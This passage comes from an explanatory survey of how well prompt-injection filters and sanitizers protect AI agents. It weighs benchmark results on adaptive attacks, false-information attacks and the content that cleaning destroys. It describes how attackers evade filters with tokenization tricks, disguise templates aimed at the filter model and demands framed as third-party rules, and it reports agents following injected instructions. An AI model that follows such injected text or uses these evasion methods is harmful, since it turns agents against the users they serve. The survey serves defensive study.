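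Proofpoint expects language models to help attackers first, by speeding up the search for vulnerabilities in webmail. In the longer term, it expects developers to use the models to find and fix flaws in their own code, which would make these attacks less effective. Attackers would then probably turn to more obscure webmail programs, and eventually to other ways into the mailbox.

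## How well do filters hold against attackers who adapt?

When attackers found a way past Roundcube, its maintainers could repair the faulty step. A text filter can't be repaired this way, so it should be judged by how it performs against an attacker who keeps trying. Several research teams have tested filters against attackers who change their wording, and the filters did much worse than they had against fixed attacks.

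### PIArena's fixed and adaptive attacks

The broadest comparison comes from PIArena, a test platform that Geng and colleagues released in April 2026. Its 13 sets of tasks contain 1,700 cases. In four sets, a model answers questions about a short passage, summarises it or extracts information from it. In three, it answers questions from several passages returned by a search. The other six use long documents for tasks that include summarising government reports, finding a particular passage and completing code. The longest documents are on average 28 times as long as the shortest.

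Each case pairs a harmless task with one of four attacker goals, in equal shares: getting the model to send the user to a phishing site, promote a product, claim that the user's access has expired, or pretend that a system has failed. GPT-5 wrote the injections to match the subject and style of each document. An attack succeeds if the model's answer follows the injected instructions. The cases therefore test what a model writes, not agent actions such as sending an email or paying a bill.

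The table gives the average attack success rate across the 13 sets. The fixed attack combines several well-known tricks. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewords the injection and can revise it based on how the defence responds.

| Filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 86% |
| DataFilter | 22% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 92% |

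PISanitizer deletes the words that draw most of a model's attention when it is looking for instructions to follow. It was easily the best of the three filters against the fixed attack, but barely better than no filter against the adaptive one. Geng and several of the same colleagues had built PISanitizer, so they had no obvious reason to make it look weak. DataFilter held up best against the adaptive attack, but still failed more than half the time.

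(Anyone who checks these figures against the paper should use its main results table. The discussion gives DataFilter's attack success rate under two fixed attacks as 52% and 51%, but those are its utility scores. The attack success rates were 22% and 37%.)

The adaptive attack was also fast, taking about eight seconds per case. On one set of questions, it needed an average of 1.0 rounds against PromptArmor, 1.1 against DataFilter and 1.5 against PISanitizer. Since it rarely needed a second round, much of its success may come from trying many styles of wording at the start rather than from learning how a filter reacts.

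Test results depend heavily on which adaptive attack is used. On another set of questions, Geng and colleagues tried two older adaptive methods that other researchers had designed to make chatbots break their own rules. Each succeeded against PISanitizer in only 5% of cases, while the new method succeeded in 85%. A team using only the older methods could have concluded that PISanitizer withstands adaptive attacks. DataFilter did badly against all three methods, with attack success rates of 66%, 71% and 93%.

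Geng and colleagues attacked Qwen3 4B, a small open model from 2025, and used the same model to reword the injections and judge the answers. They checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 98, so the judging is probably sound. It is less clear how larger models would change the results, since a stronger target might ignore more injections and a stronger attacker might write better ones.

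### Why DataFilter did better in its developers' tests

Wang and colleagues, who developed DataFilter, reported an average attack success rate of 2.2%. PIArena found a rate ten times as high, even with a fixed attack. Geng and colleagues also ran the filter on the three test sets that Wang and colleagues had used, and attacks succeeded in 0% of cases on InjecAgent, 1% on SEP and 8% on AgentDojo. These results are close to the original ones, so the filter was working, and most of the gap must come from the new tasks rather than a bad setup.

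The most likely reason is that PIArena's injections fit the documents around them. In older test sets, the injected request is often unrelated to the text, like a geography question in the middle of a product review. DataFilter's training data also combined unrelated examples, so the filter may have learned to detect changes of subject. It could then miss a recommendation for a brand of boots injected into an article about hiking, because the subject stays the same.

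PIArena's results also suggest that DataFilter relies on the conspicuous features of older attacks. Geng and colleagues tested a plain version of each injection, which states the request without added tricks. Without a filter, it succeeded in 56% of cases, compared with 72% for the other fixed attack. With DataFilter, it succeeded more often than the other attack, at 37% compared with 22%, and on the four sets with short passages it succeeded 71% to 80% of the time. The tricks that make an injection more effective against a model apparently also make it easier for the filter to find.

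The adaptive attack's 58% average combines an average of 88% on the seven sets with shorter texts and 23% on the six with long documents. DataFilter damaged some of the long documents so badly that the model could no longer do the user's task, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that the filter is better at finding injections in long documents.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the most sophisticated attacks might defeat their filter, DataFilter. They left out attacks that use a computer search to find effective strings of characters, reasoning that these are hard to carry out against commercial models. The omission mattered little. When Geng and colleagues ran one such attack on a set of news articles, it succeeded against DataFilter in 4% of cases, while the adaptive attack, which uses ordinary language, succeeded in 68%.

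Other kinds of defence have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One marks off part of the model's input with special symbols, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In the paper's AgentDojo tests, fixed attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time, and an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Similar methods did better than paraphrasing in the tests by Pai and by Nguyen and colleagues, which used fixed attacks.

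Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, arguing that a defence is not secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. Most criminals may be unwilling to spend a day on one inbox, but that is less reassuring given that PIArena's attack took eight seconds per case.

Real attackers usually can't watch how a stranger's filter reacts, but they may be able to practise on a similar system. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that look at web pages as pictures. Its adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against detectors, protective prompts and checks on the agent's actions. Attacks that had worked on one agent also worked on others unchanged. Those defences do not rewrite pages, so the 92% figure is weak evidence about filters. However,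 anyone can practise on DataFilter, because its developers have published their model.

### Human attackers against CommandSans

Das and colleagues tested CommandSans, their word-by-word filter, by inviting human experts to attack an email agent protected by it. The agent could read, search and send messages. An attacker could place one email in the inbox, and the user then asked the agent to summarise messages about a bank. The attack succeeded if the agent sent the summaries to an outsider or sent a particular message to someone else.

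The attackers could read the source code, but not the trained classifier's internal values. They could also switch the filter off to see whether an attack worked without it, and the interface showed them which words the filter had removed. Even so, the attack success rate was 2.82% with the basic version of CommandSans, compared with 34.37% without a filter.

The percentages correspond to 355 attempts, of which 10 succeeded with the filter and 122 without it. Most attempts would have failed even without the filter, perhaps because the attackers were still experimenting. Ten successes are about 8% of 122, which is a fairer estimate than 2.82% of how often a working attack gets through.

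Two kinds of attack succeeded. One exploited the way the classifier splits words into tokens, so that it failed to recognise words the agent could still understand. The other, which succeeded only once, presented the demand as a rule set by a third party rather than as an instruction to the AI. Das and colleagues report this as 1 success in 360 submissions, or 1%, but the correct figure is about 0.3%.

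The second kind is harder to fix, although it happened only once. Das and colleagues retrained the classifier on text with random characters added, and report that this stopped all the earlier attacks that had exploited word splitting. The attack success rate fell to 1.69% (6 of 355). At most one of those six can be the attack phrased as a rule, so at least five worked for reasons Das and colleagues do not explain. The retrained classifier had an advantage because its developers already knew the attacks and nobody had yet tried to find new ones against it.

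CommandSans is designed to remove instructions to an AI, but a rule about processing payments is not clearly an instruction to anyone. If Marta's supplier writes that a copy of every order above a certain value must go to the accounts office, that may be a real policy she needs to follow. Training the filter to delete such sentences would stop some attacks but also delete real policies.

A success rate of 2.82% sounds low, but an attacker can send more than one email. If every attempt had the same chance and none affected any other, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

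1 − (1 − 0.0282)^100 ≈ 0.94

On those assumptions, an attacker would have about an even chance of success after 25 attempts. But attempts on the same filter are not independent. CommandSans should label the same text the same way each time, so resending a failed email gains little, and small variations on it will often fail for the same reason. The 94% figure is therefore too high for an attacker who keeps repeating one idea, but it may be too low for a skilled attacker who learns from each failure. An attack that works once will probably also work against other users of the same filter.

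An attacker who tries repeatedly also risks detection, since Marta might notice a hundred strange emails. Das and colleagues judged that users could not have detected 2 of the 10 attacks that got past the basic version.

### A sanitizer frozen before the test

Researchers who design both a filter and its test may unintentionally fit one to the other. Khan and P took unusual care to prevent this in *Antares-Smaug* (2026). They wrote a sanitizer after looking at four families of attack, then recorded a digital fingerprint of its code before running it on nine others. The fingerprint proves that they did not adjust the code after seeing the results.

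Khan and P were protecting Laya, a small model that reads a text and chooses one of several named options, such as a category for a customer's message. Laya writes no text and calls no tools, but other software may act on its choice without a person checking it. The attacker usually tried to make Laya choose a particular wrong option. The tests used 566 artificial texts, and the results below are for a version that Khan and P had trained further.

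The sanitizer deletes sentences that match a list of suspicious phrases and cleans up some disguised characters. It cut the success rate of injected text by 72%, from 22.9% to 6.5%, for the families of attacks used to build it, but by only 27%, from 36.8% to 27.0%, for three unseen families. It did not change Laya's accuracy on ordinary texts, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary texts and familiar attacks would have missed its weakness against new ones.

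Khan and P also wrote a broader sanitizer with the full list of attack families in mind. It reduced the success rate of attacks from the same three families to 15.5%. It also cut the damage done by disguised characters from 34.9% to 1.5%, compared with 23.7% for the frozen sanitizer. Part of the difference comes from the broader rules, but some probably comes from knowing what the test would contain. Most of the filters in earlier sections were tested without the precaution of freezing them first.

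Khan and P then let the attacker try several unseen strings on each text and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked. The last column below applies the formula from the previous section to the 18.1% success rate of a single string against the sanitizer. Comparing that column with the measured results shows how far repeated attempts are from being independent.

| Strings tried per text | No sanitizer | Frozen sanitizer | Frozen sanitizer, if attempts were independent |
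|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 53.9% | 48.6% | 63% |
| 10 | 65.3% | 60.1% | 86% |
| 34 | 87.0% | 84.2% | 99.9% |

The real rates still rise a lot, but more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because almost any string works on some texts and almost none works on others. The sanitizer reduced the attacker's success by about a fifth when the attacker tried one string, but by only 3% when the attacker tried all 34.

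Training Laya on the known attacks worked better than sanitizing its input. The unseen sentence attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for a version trained on the same number of extra examples without attacks. But an attacker who could try all 34 strings still succeeded on 58% of texts. Adding the broader sanitizer lowered this to 35%, the lowest rate that Khan and P measured.

These percentages may not carry over to agents. Laya is far smaller than the models that run agents, and it is unusually sensitive to the mere mention of an option's name. The sanitizer was also a simple set of rules, closer to a list of forbidden phrases than to DataFilter. The attacker in the table needed to know which string had worked, although these were ready-made strings and a more determined attacker could have written new ones for each text. The comparison between seen and unseen attacks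 is more likely to hold elsewhere. Khan and P had also predicted in writing that the sanitizer would cut the familiar attacks by more than 70% and the unseen sentences by less than half. (They were not right about everything, as six of their 16 predictions failed.)

### Attacks aimed at the filter itself

When a filter uses a general language model, as PromptArmor and the Sanitizer do, an attacker can write an injection that the filter classifies as harmless and the agent then follows.

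Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested how well filtering holds up against attackers who adapt. They used three stages, and each later stage included only the cases that had resisted the previous one. The first stage used a standard attack from AgentDojo. The second used seven templates that disguise an injection as harmless, trustworthy data to deceive the filter. In the third, a language model that knew how the defence worked revised its attack up to ten times.

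The test used AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks. Each row shows the share of all cases in which the attack first succeeded at that stage.

| Stage | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Templates aimed at the filter | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| Adaptive attacker | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor failed mainly at the second stage, before the attacker had adapted. It deletes only what its model identifies as an injection, so if the model misses a disguised injection, the agent receives the text unchanged. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the Sanitizer depends less on recognising familiar patterns because it rewrites the whole tool output. This is plausible, but they did not test the explanation separately.

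They also say that only the adaptive attacker gave the Sanitizer trouble, which is a little generous because the fixed templates had already succeeded in 12.5% of cases. The adaptive attacker's small gain against PromptArmor is misleading, because only 28% of cases were left for it to attack. It succeeded in about an eighth of those, compared with a fifth of the cases left for the Sanitizer. The Sanitizer's lead therefore comes entirely from the earlier stages, though this doesn't show that PromptArmor is better against an adaptive attacker, because the two sets of remaining cases were different.

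The total of 30% is far better than 75.5%, but still far from the zero that the same filter scored on the standard test. The adaptive attacker had only ten revisions, and would probably have found more failures if allowed more revisions.

The classifier in CommandSans cannot follow an attacker's instructions, but successful attacks on it show that an attacker can still make it mislabel text. The two designs therefore have different weaknesses.

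### False statements without instructions

All of these filters look for text that tells a model what to do. An attacker can sometimes get the same result by stating something false. If a user asks an assistant which supplier has the cheapest oak, a web page with an invented price can change the answer without containing any instructions.

Geng and colleagues asked a model 100 factual questions and placed false information among the passages it had to answer from. With no defence, the model gave the attacker's answer in 81% of cases. PromptArmor and DataFilter had essentially no effect, with rates of 82% and 78%, while PISanitizer lowered the rate to 67%.

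The filters let the false price through even when they work as designed, because it has the same form as a true one and Marta asked for a price. DataFilter is meant to keep text that is relevant to the task, and here that text is false. To remove it, a filter would need to have the correct price already, in which case Marta wouldn't need the web page.

Attention-Tracker, the detector that had resisted the adaptive attack, limited the success rate of false information to 1%. But its utility on the same questions was zero even without an attack, so it seems to have blocked nearly everything.

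Paraphrasing also gives little protection when the meaning of a text does the harm, because a good paraphrase keeps that meaning. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Chen, He and colleagues ran 1,000 trials, each with a different misleading document placed in a collection of medical research that a system searched before answering questions. When the search returned the false document, the system gave the attacker's answer 78.3% of the time. When GPT-4o mini first paraphrased everything the search returned, the rate was 74.4%.

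The search returned the false document in 75.7% of trials, so the attacker succeeded in about 59% of all trials without paraphrasing and 56% with it. GPT-4o mini did even worse as a detector and recognised only 2.6% of the false documents.

The attack's overall success rate barely changed when the system read 20 documents for each question instead of five. When the false document appeared among them, the attack succeeded less often, with the rate falling from 78.3% to 62.8%. But a longer list is also more likely to include the false document, which now appeared in 95.1% of trials. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 60%.

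Chen and colleagues tested paraphrasing but not filters that delete instructions. PIArena's results suggest that such filters would do little better. Geng and colleagues recommend checking untrusted content against reliable outside sources. This could work for a supplier's address or a historical fact, but it is less useful for news that only one source has reported or a price that a supplier has just set.

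Filters that look for instructions become less useful if attackers rely more on deception. Geng and colleagues cite a 2026 observation by OpenAI that the most effective real prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a criminal deceives a person with a believable story. The model then acts on a false belief, and the text may contain no instruction for a filter to find.

### What a filter adds to a model's own resistance

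Developers also train models to ignore injections, and a filter helps only against attacks the model would otherwise follow. Geng and colleagues measured this resistance by giving ten models the plain version of their injections without a filter, on one set of questions about short passages.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% |
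| GPT-5 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% |

More capable models were not reliably better at resisting injections. Gemini 3 Pro is far more capable than Qwen3 4B but followed almost as many. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the others but still followed nearly a third of the injections.

Without a filter, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 83% of the time on PIArena, but only 5% of the time when Kim and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo. An AgentDojo attack succeeds only if the model takes an action the user never requested, such as sending money to a stranger, while a PIArena attack may only require it to add a product recommendation to its answer. A model may flag the first as suspicious but not the second. PIArena's injections also fit better into the documents that contain them. Depending on which test they used, a developer could reasonably conclude that Gemini 3 Pro hardly needs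 a filter or that it badly needs one.

A model that resists most standard attacks can still benefit from a defence against stronger ones, as Gemini 3 Pro did from CausalArmor in the simulated shop. But the attacker there adapted to the customer's conversation rather than to the defence.

Against AgentDojo's standard attack, the basic version of CommandSans prevented 83% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on GPT-4o, 84% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 77% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most attacks on Claude already failed without the filter, so it had far fewer to prevent there.

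These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may resist injections better. If they do, a filter will prevent fewer successful attacks, and the ones that remain may be harder for it to catch. An injection that gets past a well-trained model will often look like ordinary content, which filters also tend to miss. So if a model follows 5% of injections and a filter misses 20%, the combined rate is probably higher than the 1% that would result if their failures were unrelated. To find out what a filter adds to a new model, a developer has to run the model with and without it, against an attacker who can adapt to both.

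## What information does rewriting destroy?

Rewriting can lose information even when nobody is attacking. Most files and messages are harmless, so most cases where it removes too much involve harmless content. A test that counts only stopped attacks does not measure these cases.

### What each kind of rebuilt file loses

The information lost depends on how the sanitizer rebuilds the file and on the organisation's policy. The table uses Votiro's three types of content disarm and reconstruction (CDR).

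| Part of the file | Flattened to a PDF or image | Active content stripped | Fully reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macros | Lost | Lost, unless the policy permits signed ones | Lost, though some products keep permitted ones |
| Formulas | Lost, only the results remain | Usually kept | Kept if the rules permit them |
| Forms | Visible, but nobody can fill them in | Usually kept, without their scripts | Kept if the rules permit them |
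| Digital signature on the file | No longer valid | No longer valid | No longer valid |
| Metadata | Mostly lost | Depends on the policy | Only permitted fields remain |
| Traces of an attack | Lost | Partly lost | Mostly lost |

A spreadsheet normally stores each formula together with its latest result, and flattening keeps only the result. Marta can still read the supplier's total for 40 boards, but she can't change the quantity to 60 and get a new total, or check how the supplier worked out the discount. Stripping usually leaves ordinary formulas alone because they only calculate values, though a policy may remove formulas that fetch data from outside the workbook.

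Forms often contain small scripts that check what people type. If rewriting removes them, Marta can still fill in an order form, but the form may accept "oak" as a quantity.

Adhatarao and Lauradoux (2021), in *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files*, reproduce a US National Security Agency (NSA) list of eleven kinds of hidden content to remove from a PDF before publishing it. The list includes scripts and metadata, but also saved form entries and reviewers' comments, which a publisher has good reason to delete. If Marta's supplier sends back a completed form, though, the entries are the reason for sending it, so the same rule would remove too much.

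Every type of rebuilding breaks a digital signature on the file. Software calculates the signature from the file's exact contents, so that a recipient can tell who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. A sanitizer changes those contents, so the check fails even if every visible word is the same. A macro's signature is separate from the file's and can stay valid if the sanitizer copies the macro exactly.

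Metadata reveals more than most senders realise. Adhatarao and Lauradoux collected 39,664 PDFs from the websites of 75 security agencies in 47 countries. A third of the files contained their creator's name, and 76% contained the name of the software used. Adhatarao and Lauradoux also compared files over time and identified an employee who had not updated their software in five years.

Hidden metadata, such as a revision log, can help an investigator establish where a document came from, but it can also help an attacker, which is why agencies try to remove it. In February 2003 the British government published a dossier on Iraq as a Word file, and the researcher Richard M. Smith used its revision log to identify the officials who had worked on the text. If a sanitizer had removed the log, he could not have identified them from the file.

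Removing the metadata fields does not remove all such information, because a name can also appear in an annotation or in the folder path of an inserted picture. Adhatarao and Lauradoux still found sensitive information in 65% of the PDFs that agencies had sanitized. They also tried converting PDFs to another format and back. This removed a lot, but they found it hard to determine exactly what had been removed, so an organisation that cleans files this way may not know what its readers have lost.

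CDR can also destroy evidence of an attack. It does not judge whether a file is malicious, so the security team cannot learn from a clean copy that someone tried to attack them. Investigators often recognise known malware by the file's fingerprint, and the rebuilt file has a different one. They can recover this evidence only if the organisation has kept the original somewhere isolated.

### How often cleaning breaks a document

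The largest measurement of breakage comes from scientific papers. Authors usually send their papers to the preprint server arXiv as source files in the typesetting language LaTeX, which arXiv publishes along with the PDF. Many of these files contain private comments between the authors, so programmers have written tools to delete them. The tools protect the author's privacy rather than the reader's computer, but like security sanitizers, they can delete too much.

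Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) ran several of these tools on 2.32 million papers. They counted a paper as broken if the tool failed, deleted something essential or changed how the PDF looked.

| Tool | Papers with hidden content removed | Papers broken |
|---|---|---|
| One-line Perl script | 95% | 4.2% |
| Google's arxiv_latex_cleaner | 91% | 19% |
| The same tool with manual options | 98% | 28% |
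| ALC-NG, built for the study | 98% | 15% |

The Perl script breaks the fewest papers because it removes the least. It deletes ordinary comments but leaves unused files and metadata in place. Google's tool, which arXiv recommends, removes more and breaks over four times as many papers.

Google's tool finds comments by searching for patterns, so it sometimes deletes text that only looks like a comment. In LaTeX, a percent sign normally starts a comment, but in a passage that the author wants printed exactly as typed, it is printed like any other character. A tool that misses this difference deletes words that readers were meant to see. Google's tool also missed thousands of real comments, some of which contained links to shared drafts.

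ALC-NG analyses the document's structure instead of searching for patterns. It passed all of the team's small tests for comment removal but broke 15% of papers. One likely reason is that LaTeX is a full programming language, in which authors can define their own commands. Word and PDF files have more predictable structures, so these rates may not apply to CDR products, but a tool can pass prepared tests and still damage a large share of real documents.

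### What filters delete from harmless text

In PIArena, Geng and colleagues also measured utility when there was no attack. PISanitizer and PromptArmor left the average at 74%, the same as without a filter. DataFilter lowered it to 63%, and most of the loss was on long documents.

| Task | No filter | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|
| Seven sets with shorter texts, average | 97% | 94% |
| Questions about long collections of articles | 54% | 40% |
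| Questions about research papers | 28% | 19% |
| Summaries of government reports | 24% | 23% |
| Summaries of news articles | 19% | 20% |
| Finding a particular passage | 100% | 34% |
| Completing code | 61% | 21% |

Some of these losses probably come from DataFilter's instructions. Wang and colleagues tell it to remove commands, requests, questions and imperative sentences, and to keep only content that directly supports the user's task. Computer code consists largely of commands, so the filter may remove it. In the passage task, only one passage supports the answer, so the filter would have to identify that passage to keep the right content.

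Length is another likely cause. A longer document gives DataFilter more chances to skip something or stop early as it copies. Its training examples were mostly short, so it had little training in copying documents as long as a government report.

The summaries hardly changed, perhaps because a paragraph missing from the source text can go unnoticed in a summary. The scoring may also hide some damage, since it measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary.

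On the passage task, DataFilter reduced utility more than the attacks did. Under PIArena's fixed attack, the model found the right passage in 74% of cases without a filter and 34% with DataFilter. The score with DataFilter was also 34% when there was no attack, which suggests that the filter caused nearly all of the loss. Leaving the filter out would not have been safe, though, because the attacker succeeded in 59% of the unfiltered cases.

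Another sign of damage is the attack success rate measured without any attack. It should be close to zero, but it was 13% with DataFilter on the passage task. Half of PIArena's attacks try to make the model report an expired account or a system failure. A model that could not find its passages may have reported a similar problem, which the judge may have wrongly counted as a successful attack.

PISanitizer shows that a filter can stop most fixed attacks without this damage, probably because ordinary documents contain few words that attract the kind of attention it looks for. PromptArmor's unchanged score is less impressive because PromptArmor also missed most of the attacks.

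### Instructions that the agent needs

PIArena's tasks rarely require a model to follow an instruction it finds in a document, but agents often have to. For example, a checkout page may tell a customer to verify the account with a code sent by email, and the agent can't finish the purchase without following that instruction.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, February 2026) is a test built around this problem. Each of its 60 tasks in online shopping, software projects and daily life depends on at least one helpful instruction in third-party content. For example, a bank asks for a one-time code, a website asks for an email address before it will give a discount, or a colleague's message asks the agent to share meeting notes and schedule an event. The agent can't plan the whole task in advance because it finds these instructions along the way. By the team's count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97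 tasks require the agent to replan in this way.

AgentDyn's tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Attackers can only place text where a stranger plausibly could, such as in an advertisement on a web page.

Li and colleagues tested three detectors, which they call filters. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Detector | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
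|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33% | 55.52% | 37.80% |
| ProtectAI | 0.00% | 0.56% | 0.85% |
| PIGuard | 10.00% | 1.46% | 1.67% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.00% | 20.80% | 27.15% |

ProtectAI stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed no tasks with it, even when there was no attack. PromptGuard 2 did not reduce utility without an attack, but under attack it cut utility by more than half, because it discarded the whole page or email whenever it detected an injection. More capable models did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.67% of the tasks without a detector and none with ProtectAI.

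Geng and colleagues found that filters also lose a lot on AgentDyn, although a filter that removes only the injection should avoid such losses. They tested three filters on AgentDyn and AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o.

| Filter | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 42% | 56% | 40% |
| PISanitizer | 63% | 7% | 43% | 7% |
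| DataFilter | 68% | 8% | 25% | 3% |
| PromptArmor | 38% | 6% | 6% | 1% |

DataFilter had the highest utility on AgentDojo, 16 percentage points above the undefended agent. On AgentDyn, its utility was less than half that of the undefended agent. A developer who tested it only on AgentDojo could conclude that it makes agents more useful.

Geng and colleagues do not label their utility figures as measured with or without an attack, but they almost certainly measured them under attack. They ran the standard attack, and their undefended result of 56% matches the 55.52% that Li and colleagues report under attack. A clean run also has only 60 tasks, so no clean score would round to 56% or to PromptArmor's 6%. Completing 33 tasks would give 55%, for example, and completing 34 would give 57%.

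The attacks probably explain little of the drop, since the undefended agent did about as well with them as without. The filters must have removed helpful instructions, or other content near the injections. PromptArmor's model could easily misclassify a sentence telling the reader to fetch a code from an inbox as an injection.

The helpful and harmful instructions in AgentDyn can be very similar. In one task, a friend asks for a replacement light bulb and gives a password for the shop. Neither team tested CommandSans, which is designed to keep requests addressed to people. Many of AgentDyn's instructions address whoever carries out the task, so it is hard to guess which ones CommandSans would keep.

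DataFilter also did badly on pages from WASP, a set of tests for web-browsing agents. Geng and colleagues gave a model one page from each of 84 cases and checked whether its answer contained the keywords of the correct action. DataFilter reduced the score from 62% to 6%. Web pages contain many short commands such as "submit" and "reply", and the filter may have deleted the controls the agent needed. PISanitizer and PromptArmor preserved utility on these pages but did not reduce the attack success rate.

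AgentDyn is deliberately difficult, and most real workloads will include some tasks that need no outside instructions. It does not measure how common such instructions are, so its percentages are better read as a warning than as a forecast of results in an ordinary office.

### How small losses add up

A filter can seem accurate on individual tool outputs and still ruin many long tasks. Suppose a task uses seven tool outputs, about the average number of steps in AgentDyn, and the agent needs something from each. If the filter keeps what is needed with probability 0.95 each time, and the errors are independent, the chance that it keeps everything is:

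0.95^7 ≈ 0.70

About three in ten tasks would lose something the agent needed. To keep everything the agent needs in 95% of tasks, the filter would have to succeed on about 99.3% of individual outputs.

The same calculation can be reversed to estimate how often a filter keeps what the agent needs. With DataFilter, the agent's utility on AgentDyn was 45% of its utility with no defence. If deletion caused the whole drop and each task needed seven outputs, DataFilter must have kept the needed content in about 89% of outputs. Under the same assumptions, the figure is 96% for PISanitizer and 73% for PromptArmor. Nobody measured these rates directly, but they show how a filter that keeps the needed content nine times out of ten could reduce an agent's utility by more than half.

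Real errors are not independent, because a filter that deletes one request for a verification code will probably delete the next one too. Its errors will therefore cluster in certain tasks. More tasks would escape damage than the formula predicts, but some kinds of task would fail nearly every time. An agent may also recover from an error by reading a page again or finding the same fact elsewhere.

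Long tasks are harder even without a filter. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o under attack with no defense, it completed every two-step task but only 23.6% of tasks with more than ten steps.

### Filters that kept almost everything

Some filters have deleted very little harmless text. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of cleaning documents, including patient records and research papers, before a language model used them to write training questions and answers. They inserted 17 types of instruction into the documents, then measured how often six models followed them and what share of the harmless characters each filter kept.

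| Filter | Harmless characters kept | Inserted instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87.7% |
| Keywords and patterns | 100.0% | 12.6% |
| PromptArmor | 98.4% | 66.3% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 93.0% | 22.0% |

The simplest filter did best on both measures. It splits a document into sentences and paragraphs and drops any that match a list of suspicious keywords or patterns. Research papers and patient records seldom contain such phrases, so it had almost nothing to delete by mistake. It might keep much less of an inbox, where messages often contain instructions. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, which favours a keyword list.

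Counting characters is an imperfect way to measure loss. An account number might make up 0.1% of an email but be the only part the agent needs to make a payment. A filter that deleted only that number would score 99.9% for retention, but the payment would fail.

Alimaskina and colleagues found that the ProtectAI classifier kept 93% of the harmless characters, but on AgentDyn, GPT-4o completed no tasks with the same classifier in place. They used the classifier to remove individual segments, so a false alarm deleted a sentence or paragraph, while in AgentDyn it deleted the whole tool output. Their documents also contained far fewer legitimate instructions than AgentDyn's tasks. How much information a classifier destroys therefore depends on both its accuracy and how much the system deletes after an alarm.

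### Harmless characters that change

Unicode normalisation can change a document's meaning without deleting a word. A common form called NFKC turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so "10²" becomes "102". It also splits ½ into separate characters. If Marta's supplier offers boards 1½ inches thick, her assistant may read "11/2".

Shill and Nandi (2026) measured how often cleaning changes ordinary text in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, a study of software that tries to recognise AI writing. They used two tables to replace lookalike characters, such as a Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "a". Unicode's full table of 1,861 replacements caught 98.0% of the disguised characters but altered 15% of the clean documents. A table of 47 replacements chosen for the expected attacks altered 3% of the clean documents but caught only 61.8% of the disguised characters.

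The full table does more damage because it maps many different characters to the same letter. A character that looks like a capital "I", for example, can become a lowercase "l". A person would probably read past the mistake, but a product code or password with the wrong letter will not work.

Removing invisible characters was safer. After Shill and Nandi inserted zero-width characters and then removed them, 97% of documents matched the originals exactly. The rest differed because NFKC normalization changed some of the original characters.

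Both collections of text were in English, where these methods do the least harm. A table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would corrupt ordinary Russian words. Persian and several Indian languages use zero-width characters to control how neighbouring letters join, so a filter that deletes them all can misspell words in a harmless message.

### Who wrote it and where it came from

Rewriting can also destroy provenance, the record of who wrote the content and where it came from. An agent may need that record more than the exact wording. Li and colleagues point out that the same instruction can be trustworthy in a website's official controls and suspicious in a customer review. In one of AgentDyn's pages, the HTML labels the space where attackers can insert text as an advertisement. A cleaner that strips all HTML would remove that label and make the advertiser's words look like the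 page's own content.

SPILLWAY's check on an agent's actions also depends on where data came from. If a filter merged an email's sender field and body into one paragraph before the check, the check could not distinguish an address in the sender field from one in the body.

Summarising is especially likely to lose the record of who said what. Agents that work for a long time have to condense their earlier conversation to make room for more. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, found that coding agents can lose this record if they turn the conversation into plain text before summarising it, while those that keep each message's role in a separate field do not. The software can recover some of the record by comparing the summary with the user's original messages. In Dabirsiaghi's tests, this check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of the legitimate content.

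Paraphrasing removes the author's style, which is a subtler kind of provenance. Shill and Nandi took human and AI-written documents and had a model paraphrase each one five times. Before paraphrasing, one detector gave a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text 95% of the time. With the paraphrases, that fell to 81%, because they reflected the style of the model that wrote them. Marta might notice that an email doesn't sound like her supplier, but she would be less likely to notice from a paraphrase.

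Provenance does not show whether a statement is true, and a system that relies on it too heavily can also lose information. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested an agent memory system that labels each memory by the channel it came through. When the agent recalls something, the system ranks memories by a score for how well each one matches the question, minus a penalty if it came through an untrusted channel.

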